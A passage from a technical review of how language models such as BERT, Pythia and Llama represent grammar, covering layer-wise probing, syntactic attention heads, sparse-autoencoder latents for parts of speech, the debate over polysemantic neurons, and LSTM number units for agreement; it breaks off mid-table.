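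For the third task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, Liu and colleagues compared answer tokens with the rest. Answer tokens were more repelling from layer 9 upwards, with a rank correlation of −0.60 at layer 9 and −0.999 at layer 12. The difference was not significant in layers 1 to 8. But the model had learned to mark the start and end of the answer from its final vectors, so training should make answer tokens stand out there. The result reflects that training more than how BERT organises language by itself. The ablations cover only BERT and only English, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the other models depend on magnets in the same way.

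### Grammar and meaning in large decoders

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, also obtained their main result without trained probes, using a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. They collected about 2,000 pairs of English sentences with the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. To measure similarity at a layer, they found a sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals and checked how close the partners of those two sentences were to each other. A score of 1 means the partners are always nearest neighbours too, and 0 means there is no relation.

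Pairs with the same structure scored above 0.7 at every layer when Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens, and above 0.4 when they averaged the vectors, which discards token order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Meaning therefore appears later than grammar but doesn't replace it. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, gave broadly the same results. "Grammar" here means only a sequence of word classes in sentences of at most ten words. Because both sentences in a pair have articles and prepositions in the same places, some of the early similarity may come from the words themselves.

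Acevedo and colleagues then tried to separate structure from meaning. To remove structure, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same structure, which blurs their different meanings, and removed the direction of that average from the original sentence's vector. To remove meaning, they did the same with the average of the sentence's translations into six languages. They measured the effect with a linear probe that identifies the sequence of word classes and a test of whether the right paraphrase is among the three most similar sentences. Each figure is the best over all layers, in per cent.

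| Removed from the sentence | Word-class sequence identified | Paraphrase among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Structure | 10 | 90 |
| Structure of an unrelated sentence | 81 | 85 |
| Meaning | 85 | 66 |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85 | 83 |

Removing structure almost eliminates the grammar score and slightly improves the search for paraphrases. Removing meaning has the opposite pattern, with a smaller effect. So the model partly separates the two, using different directions within the same vectors. The separation is not perfect, because when Acevedo and colleagues used their neighbour measure instead, removing structure lowered the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers. The two averages together also account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length.

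Other recent work also finds that grammar stays readable. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares questions containing a finite clause (one with a tensed verb) with questions containing a more reduced clause. In all 13 decoders, the structural probe's distances were larger with the finite clause. The difference was significant in 94% of layers in the median model and in 63% in Gemma-3-1B, the model with the weakest effect. The steady inflection scores that Li and Subramani found in English also appear in Chinese, German, French and Russian, at over 90% for most depths, and in Turkish, at 80 to 90%.

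Li and Subramani found that a word's base form becomes harder to recover in deeper layers, most of all in Turkish, where accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. This conflicts with the grammar-to-meaning map, because a word's base form has more to do with meaning than with grammar. The map therefore works better for the meaning of a whole sentence than for the meaning of single words, which a model represents from the start.

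A similar order appears during training. In Pythia-6.9B, Acevedo and colleagues found that the structural averages accounted for up to about half of a vector's squared length very early in training, while the share for meaning grew more slowly. Li and Subramani found inflection highly readable at the earliest checkpoints of the same model and of OLMo-2-7B.

### Stages of processing, and what happens when layers change places

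Probing and similarity measures show what a layer contains. To learn what layers do, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped single layers or swapped two neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and measured the effect on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was skipped, which was catastrophic. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers did similar damage. Elsewhere, swapping two layers did less harm than skipping one, so the middle layers still contribute when they run in the wrong order.

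From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. Early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. The layers up to about the middle build up features of the text, but make little progress towards the next word. Lad and colleagues saw this by comparing each intermediate residual stream with the model's stored token vectors, as the model itself does after the last layer.
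3. In the second half, MLPs contribute more, and neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common.
4. At the end, neurons that lower the probability of tokens outnumber them, and the prediction sharpens.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives separate evidence for the joining stage. It describes neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which reaches the model as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian". It also explains part of the joining from the weights, without running the model on any text.

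These stages only partly match the old map. Joining word pieces comes before any grammar, and the second half of the network mostly chooses the next word, which the map leaves out because researchers probed BERT for labels rather than predictions. Grammar and sentence meaning would both belong mainly to the second stage. Lad and colleagues describe a shift from syntactic to semantic features within that stage, but they base this on earlier studies, and their own experiments do not separate the two. They also call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and expect several stages to run at once. The largest model they studied had 6.9 billion weights, so the scheme needs testing on current models.

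The swaps count against a strict division of labour between neighbouring layers. If one middle layer parsed the sentence and the next built meaning from the finished parse, swapping them should do serious damage. But each swap moves a layer by only one place, so the test doesn't rule out a gradual change from grammar to meaning over thirty layers.

Word classes and local grammar tend to become readable in the lower layers and mostly remain so, while the meaning of the whole sentence tends to become readable towards the middle. The order in which parsing, entities and roles become readable depends too much on the examples to count as a property of the network. A network can also keep using information well above the layer where it first becomes readable. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, BERT still relied on part of speech at layer 11.

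## Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Only heads move information from one word to another, so they are a natural place to look for relations that link two words, such as a verb and its object. In 2019, three groups compared the heads' attention patterns with the links in dependency trees.

### Matching a head to a relation

In "She ate the red apple", "apple" is the direct object and depends on the verb "ate". A head might follow the rule "from a direct object, attend to its verb". To test such rules, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on newspaper sentences annotated with dependency trees. For each word, they took the other word it attended to most as the head's prediction, ignoring BERT's special tokens. Where BERT had split a word into several tokens, they summed the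 attention going to those tokens and averaged the attention coming from them. A head's accuracy on a relation is the percentage of that relation's links it predicts correctly. The method trains no classifier, so a high score can't come from a probe that has learned the task.

A head can be accurate without following grammar, though. A determiner usually stands just before its noun, so a head that always looked one word ahead would often be right. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed offset for the relation. For objects, that offset is two words back, which finds the verb in "ate the apple" but not in "ate apples" or "ate the red apple". The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "8-10" means head 10 of layer 8.

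| From → to | Best head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner → noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object → verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary → verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive → noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition → its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective → noun | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun → noun it modifies | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject → verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
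| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Position explains nearly all of the result for nouns that modify other nouns, as in "apple pie", but it cannot explain the results for objects and determiners. Each row shows the best of 144 heads, tested in both directions, so a lead of 0.2 points is not evidence that a head follows the relation. The result for the link between subject and verb, on which agreement depends, is one of the weaker ones.

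Head 5-4 also did well on coreference. It attended most from a noun or pronoun to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word scored 52%, and a small set of hand-written rules scored 69%.

### Why no head parses a whole sentence

The last row of the table shows that even the best head finds only about a third of all links. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a more favourable test in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* They used BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and joined the words of each sentence into the tree with the largest total attention, starting from the correct root. The resulting trees were not much better than those made by linking every word to its neighbour. The best heads again did well on single relations, finding 86.4% of objects, compared with 40.5% for a fixed offset and 12.9% for a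 BERT with random weights.

A likely reason is that each head specialises. Head 8-10's function applies to objects, but its attention shares must sum to 1 for every word. Clark and colleagues found that in this head, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP], the token that marks the end of a text. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives over half of all attention. From layer 5 upwards, small changes to this attention have little effect on BERT's predictions, so the researchers suggest that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply.

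Together, the heads capture much more of the tree than any single head does. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that combined the attention of all 144 heads, weighting each head according to the two words involved. It found the right parent for 77% of words, substantially more than the same probe on a BERT with random weights above its embeddings. Htut and colleagues still concluded that attention reveals only part of what BERT has learned about syntax.

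They also trained BERT further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The best head's accuracy on clauses that act as subjects, as in "What she said surprised me", then rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But all the reported scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the test may have included only 27 such clauses, with the best head getting four more right after the training.

### Pruning a translation network

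High accuracy on a relation does not show that the network needs the head. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested this on networks that translate from English, concentrating on the 48 heads that process the source sentence. They described three roles:

- Positional heads gave their highest attention to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
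- Syntactic heads beat the best fixed offset for a relation by at least 10%.
- One head in the first layer looked for rare words. In a network trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66% of sentences, leaving aside those made up entirely of very common words.

The accuracy of the syntactic heads depended on the training text. In English–Russian networks, the best head for finding a verb's subject was 77% accurate after training on subtitles and 45% after training on the more formal WMT collection, against baselines of 45% and 35%. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because 53% of subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT. Russian verbs often change with the person of the subject, so finding the subject is more useful for translating subtitles.

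To prune heads, they multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty for every gate likely to stay open:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the WMT network's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points from about 30. The subtitle network lost 0.25 points when only four heads remained. With 17 heads left, it still had heads in all three roles.

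These results show how few heads a network can function with, but not which ones it used before pruning. The remaining heads kept learning, and some positional heads began to track syntax as pruning removed others. Networks trained from the start with equally few heads translated worse than pruned ones, so the extra heads seem to help during training.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention pattern shows how much weight a head gives each word, but the head multiplies each weight by the word's value vector before adding the results. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a verb whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10% to a comma whose value vector has length 5, the verb contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the comma one of length 0.5. Two heads can also have identical patterns while one copies the verb's tense and the other its meaning, and later layers may not use either.

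Changing what a head outputs is therefore more informative. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports such experiments on translation. A model is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has produced "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture", because the noun comes before the adjective here. A second prompt asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective "rode" comes before the noun. The researchers inserted activations from the Dutch prompt into the French one. If only the word order carries over, the model should continue with "verte", the French for "green".

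In Llama 3 8B, patching layer 14 changed the word order. Patching from layer 17 onwards also changed the language, and patching from layer 19 onwards changed the content as well. One head in layer 14 had a particularly large influence on word order, as did one in layer 15 of Aya Expanse, another multilingual model. In the smaller mGPT, several heads shared this influence. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly found attention behaviours spread over several heads.

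The researchers then replaced the chosen head's output with its average for another target language. Predictions usually changed more if that language had a different word order, but the changes were small. Llama 3 and Aya Expanse did not show this effect when the original target was German. Even patching a whole layer raised the probability of words like "verte" by at most 0.10 on average.

### Discouraging syntactic attention during training

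Ablating a head in a fully trained network can also mislead. Attention to grammatical neighbours might develop early and later become useless, yet still be hard to remove because other parts of the network have adjusted to it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, therefore studied BERT during training. They measured syntactic attention by counting the links found together by the best head for each relation. This score rose abruptly early in training, and accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

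The order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but something else could have caused both. To find out, the researchers added a term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error in predicting hidden words, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention share between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. These are the results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three runs:

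| Syntactic attention | Prediction error | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for learning to handle complex grammar. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, and networks penalized for syntactic attention during training still scored 17 points above that, compared with the usual 24. Their prediction error also rose, which suggests that the penalty damaged more than grammar. Encouraging syntactic attention did not improve grammar, and its strength did not correlate with the networks' abilities across ordinary training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

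Briefly discouraging syntactic attention made it appear sooner and more strongly afterward, but if the discouragement lasted too long, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. Chen and colleagues think that BERT first learns another useful strategy, which competes with syntactic attention.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied a similar penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models and also found lower BLiMP scores. They mainly wanted to explain why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. Discouraging syntactic attention tended to improve those predictions. But when they ablated heads one at a time in trained models, they found no reliable link between how syntactic a head was and how much removing it changed the fit to reading times.

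### Extracting rules from the weights

The 2019 studies could find only relations that linguists had already named, and they described which tokens heads attended to. Newer work tries to derive explicit rules from the network. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small. For each latent, they examined which earlier and current tokens activate it.

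They described the head's input with the latents of another sparse autoencoder and computed two scores from the weights:

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u \qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

Here $d_k$ and $d_q$ are the directions of two input latents, $u$ is the direction that reads the output latent, and the $W$ matrices produce the head's values, queries and keys. The value score measures how much an earlier token with latent $k$ adds to the output latent if the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a current token with latent $q$ attends to that earlier token.

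If both scores are positive, they give a skip-gram rule, "$k$, then anything, then $q$". For example, one latent in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. There are hundreds of millions of possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues kept 10,000 candidates for each output latent and ranked them by their weights or by their effect on a small sample of text.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to predict most of the output latents well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a latent most strongly with random texts where it was inactive. Random texts contain few near misses, so the test rarely penalized rules that applied too widely. It also didn't account for how active the latent was.

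Skip-gram rules fail when tokens compete for attention. Another first-layer latent responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears. The value scores are 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", and the attention scores are 0.079 and 0.097. If each input latent has an activation of 10 and the head attends only to these two tokens, the attention scores become 7.9 and 9.7, which gives "twitter" 86% of the attention. The output falls from 1.19 to about 0.11, mostly because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule.

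Such distractors are common. The paper reports in one passage that over a quarter of first-layer latents have one, and in another that over a third do. Adding a distracting word to the start of a text lowered the latent's activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. A few latents followed counting rules. For example, one became more active when "games" appeared several times.

The method also assumes that the same input latent attracts the attention and supplies the content. A head that detects whether the previous word was an adjective would break this assumption, because it would attend based on position but copy information about word class. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) focus on what attracts the attention. They split the query-key space into a few interpretable parts, such as one for categories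 of meaning, and attribute attention scores to them.

Programs can express more than lists of word pairs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, often recovered short programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried heads in ordinary language models. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of each head's attention and asked for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They scored a predicted pattern $\hat{A}$ by its overlap with the real one, $A$:

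$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a head divides a word's attention 80 to 20 between two tokens and the program predicts 100 to 0, the overlap for that word is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one written for a different head. Many of the programs only attend to the first token. The fit was poorest for BERT, the model in which the older studies had found their grammatical heads.

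Hayes and colleagues then replaced the heads' attention patterns with programs and ran the models. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16%. They also replaced 30 to 40% of heads without a significant loss on question-answering tests, and concluded that the programs almost completely captured what those heads do. But GPT-2 did about as well on these tests when they deleted the same heads instead, until roughly half were gone. For many of the replaced heads, the tests therefore don't show whether the program is correct.

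## Whether each part of speech has its own neuron or feature

A part of speech is a property of a single word, so it may be represented in MLP neurons, which process one token at a time, rather than in attention heads, which connect words. In the simplest case, one neuron would fire on every noun and nothing else. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested more than 100 properties of text, including parts of speech, verb tenses and dependency relations.

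### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its score can't be attributed to any one of them. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it classifies by whether one neuron's activation is above or below a threshold.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because one layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 of them, which makes about 134 million possible pairs alone. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between words with the property and words without it. When $k$, the number of neurons to choose, was small, they then searched exactly for the best subset. For larger $k$, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest coefficients, retrained, and repeated until few were left.

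They scored each probe by precision, the share of the words it picks out that really have the property, and recall, the share of the words with the property that it picks out. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a text contains 100 verbs, and a neuron fires on 60 words, 54 of which are verbs. Its precision is 90%, its recall is 54%, and its F1 score is about 0.68. A neuron like this may represent a category narrower than "verb". A neuron with high recall and low precision may represent a broader category, or it may be polysemantic.

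Two neurons in Pythia-6.9B clearly respond to grammar, but neither matches a standard grammatical category exactly. A search for passive verbs found neuron 8,915 in layer 8, which fires on all of them, such as "written" in "the letter was written by a clerk". It also fires on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify a noun, as in "the letter written yesterday". A search for verbs found neuron 7,566 in layer 9, which fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, plural main verbs or certain participles.

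The number of neurons a probe needed to identify parts of speech hardly changed with model size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that parts of speech are useful enough for even small models to learn. By contrast, single neurons for facts about people and for some kinds of context appeared only in larger models.

When a probe identifies a part of speech poorly from one neuron but well from five, the reason may be superposition, or the category may be a collection of smaller ones. For example, a model could have one neuron for animal nouns and another for place names, and a noun probe would need both. In a collection like this, usually only one of the neurons fires on any given noun, whereas in superposition several fire together and each also responds to unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found the superposition pattern for the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer responded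 to it and to much else, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from other word combinations.

A high F1 score can also mislead if the test data contain few counterexamples that resemble the target. One neuron scored above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but these accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples. The search can also miss neurons, because once a probe includes one good verb neuron, adding a second that fires on the same words does not improve its predictions.

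### Rewriting a vector as a few latents

If neurons mix several things, researchers can look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(Wx + b) \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

The matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ give every latent a score for the vector $x$. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the sum of a constant vector $c$ and each remaining latent's direction $d_f$ multiplied by its score $z_f$. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions $d_f$ to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

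For example, an autoencoder might have three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If each latent's score is the dot product of its direction with the input, and the constants are zero, the vector (1.2, 1.6) gets scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If the autoencoder can keep only one latent, it keeps the third, which has the highest score, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the vector exactly. The sparse code therefore represents the vector with one nonzero score instead of two coordinates.

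Nothing in this training refers to grammar, so a researcher has to find out afterwards what each latent responds to. The researcher also chooses the number of latents. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this number to a knob for resolution, with more latents giving a finer view of the model. A category that has one latent in a small autoencoder may therefore have many in a large one.

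### Seventeen word classes in Llama-3-8B

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues tested whether the latents of a publicly available autoencoder match parts of speech. The autoencoder turns each 4,096-number vector from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, close to the output, into 131,072 latents. Their labelled text was GUM, an English treebank with 17 part-of-speech tags and 252,284 words from academic writing, news, blogs, legal texts and other genres.

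If the model splits a word into several tokens, they used the first token's latents. This may reduce accuracy on long words, because the first token contains no information about the word's ending.

For every tag $c$, they trained a linear classifier to separate words with that tag from all others, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. They ranked the latents by their positive coefficients and asked how many of the top ones were needed to catch nearly all the words. The coverage of the top $k$ latents is

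$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|} \sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, \ell \in L_c^{(k)} : a_\ell(t) > 0\big]$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of words tagged $c$, $L_c^{(k)}$ contains the top $k$ latents, and $a_\ell(t)$ is the activation of latent $\ell$ on word $t$. The bracket equals 1 if at least one of these latents is active and 0 otherwise. The group for a tag is the smallest set of top latents that covers 95% of the words with that tag.

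Coverage takes no account of false alarms, since a latent that fired on every word in English would cover every tag by itself. Bondielli and colleagues therefore also computed $M_{c,c'}$, the share of words tagged $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ is active. From this they derived a distinctiveness score:

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

The score is 1 if no other group fires on words tagged $c$. If all 17 groups fire equally often, it is 1/17, or about 0.06. The table gives the sizes of some of the groups, worked out from the paper's percentages, and their results on sentences not used to choose the latents.

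| Tag | Latents in the group | New words covered | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 97.6% | 0.26 |
| Determiner | 11 | 97.7% | 0.35 |
| Preposition | 16 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| Pronoun | 20 | 97.0% | 0.23 |
| Noun | 34 | 94.9% | 0.34 |
| Interjection | 38 | 92.4% | 0.09 |
| Verb | 52 | 95.2% | 0.30 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 97.3% | 0.27 |
| Adverb | 72 | 96.0% | 0.22 |
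| Adjective | 81 | 94.4% | 0.31 |

No part-of-speech tag has its own latent. Determiners and conjunctions come closest, each with a different latent that dominates its classifier. The top latent for verbs is less dominant, and no latent stands out for adjectives. Each tag's group of latents still fires on that tag's words in new text, but it also fires on many other words. Mean distinctiveness over the 17 tags was 0.27. About 2.8 groups fire on an average noun (0.949 / 0.336), and only one of them is the noun group.

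Some of this overlap arises because English words can belong to more than one part of speech. The verb and noun groups overlap on pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink", and words such as "after" and "since" can be prepositions or conjunctions. Interjections do worst, probably because the treebank's interjection tag includes words like "well", "like" and "God", which usually belong to other classes.

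The groups contain 498 latents in total, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier using only these 498 latents tagged 87% of words correctly in cross-validation, about as many as with the full code. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced all 498 with random latents, accuracy fell to 24%. This control is fairly easy to beat because most latents are active on few words. Often, no latent in a random set will be active on the word being tagged. Random latents that fire as often as the chosen ones would make a harder test.

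Results were worse on short invented sentences. Bondielli and colleagues put 160 nouns and 20 verbs into templates such as "I see the dog" and "I walk", and counted a tag as predicted whenever its group was active. Recall averaged 0.94 and precision 0.19, or about five predicted tags per word. Precision was low partly because some latents respond to the first token of a text, whatever it is. When the researchers put "1." in front of "I saw the cute cat", latents that had fired on "I" fired on "1" instead. In a sentence of two or three words, the first word has a large effect on the average.

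### Word classes or lists of words

Closed classes, such as determiners and conjunctions, mostly need fewer latents than open classes, such as verbs and adjectives. Bondielli and colleagues interpret the number of latents mainly as a measure of how varied the words of a class are, and point out that a smaller number doesn't show that the model has a neater concept of the class. Suppose one latent fires on "and", one on "or" and one on "but", and these words make up 97% of the conjunctions in a text. Those three latents would pass the 95% threshold, although none of them represents conjunctions as a class.

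The ranking of the classes by number of latents also changes with depth. At layer 2, nouns needed only 12 latents and prepositions 71, but at layer 30 nouns needed more than prepositions. Conjunctions that introduce a clause, such as "because", needed 7 latents at layer 2, 51 at layer 15 and 17 at layer 30. The total changed little across these layers, from 530 to 501 to 498. Because the counts for individual classes vary so much between layers, a class's count at one layer is a poor guide to how the model represents that class in general.

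The baselines are directly relevant to whether a neuron or feature represents a part of speech or particular words. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all 17 tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 88% | 0.78 |
| Layer 30 activations | 92% | 0.84 |
| Word embeddings (layer 0) | 88% | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, random labels | 54% | 0.42 |

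(One sentence in the paper puts the first macro F1 at 0.97, but the gap to random labels that it reports fits 0.78.)

The embedding results suggest that the identity of the word plays more than the minor role Bondielli and colleagues assign to it. An embedding contains no context, yet it predicts the tags exactly as well as latents taken after some thirty layers. Bondielli and colleagues base their conclusion on the random-label control used to calculate selectivity. That control measures only word-by-word memorising, so it misses what similar words have in common, which embeddings also reflect.

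The raw activations of layer 30 score four points higher than the embeddings, so the layer contains additional information, presumably from context. The classifier on latents only ties with the embeddings on average, but it could still do better on ambiguous words. Separate scores for those words would show whether it does.

Bondielli and colleagues also did not test whether Llama uses any of these latents, and they warn against treating a classifier's coefficients as causal evidence. The 498 latents are good indicators of word class in Llama's activations, but their role in its grammar will remain unknown until someone ablates the groups and compares the effect with that of ablating equally active latents.

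### The 2026 argument over neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are an unnatural unit for human understanding because they are polysemantic. In its small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

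Cammarata reports that preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B gave very different results. The audits counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since each sign can have its own function. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

Such figures depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards each as having one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge could call them polysemantic. The essay presents the 90% as a rough indication, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

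In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues checked whether short written descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test would not work for a noun neuron, because almost every passage contains nouns. Their token-by-token test is closer to what grammar requires. In that test, activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, though only where the neuron fired strongly.

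Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. In two other networks of this type, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting. If a router sent mostly verbs to one expert, every neuron in it would look like a verb neuron, even one that responded to all its input alike. It is unknown whether this affects the network Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives than the routers in the other two networks do.

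Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by their output, using the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Their figure of about 1% for unrelated concepts counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, so it leaves out neurons that help with one thing in one sentence and something unrelated in the next. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

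Some researchers dispute that interference between unrelated features was a false alarm. *Signal in the Noise* reports that two small models share interference patterns, and that interventions built from these patterns also shifted the predictions of much larger models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position and expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On that view, the many latents per tag found in Llama's residual stream are compatible with neurons that each have one job.

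Even if Cammarata is entirely right, there may be no noun neuron. The audits count the jobs per neuron, but a claim about parts of speech requires counting the neurons per category. If a network had a separate neuron for each of 10,000 nouns, and each responded only to its own noun, it would have no polysemantic neurons and nothing that represents "noun". A neuron for the Titanic is a small step toward such a network. A noun neuron could also be polysemantic, for example if it fired on all nouns and also on French text.

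There is little direct evidence on grammar, and it doesn't favour one neuron per category. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the texts that activate a neuron into clusters. In one example, one cluster is for causes and another is for the use of prepositions. This neuron may be less mixed than it sounds, because English often expresses causes with prepositions, as in "died from hunger". Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the probability of most capitalised tokens, especially words such as "Finally" and "However", and lower that of most lower-case ones, so both their input and output make grammatical sense. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 neurons to control the model's choice of verb.

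## The units and circuits behind grammatical agreement

To choose the verb in "the keys to the cabinet are", a network has to detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information past the singular noun "cabinet", and use it at the verb. Different components could handle these steps, so a search for "the agreement neuron" may find only one of the components involved. The first clear success came from a recurrent network, which has to hold the subject's number in memory while it reads other words.

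### Two number units in a recurrent network

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a network with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still assigned a higher probability to the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the car greets the guy".

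Two units stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Start of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys | 100 | – | – |

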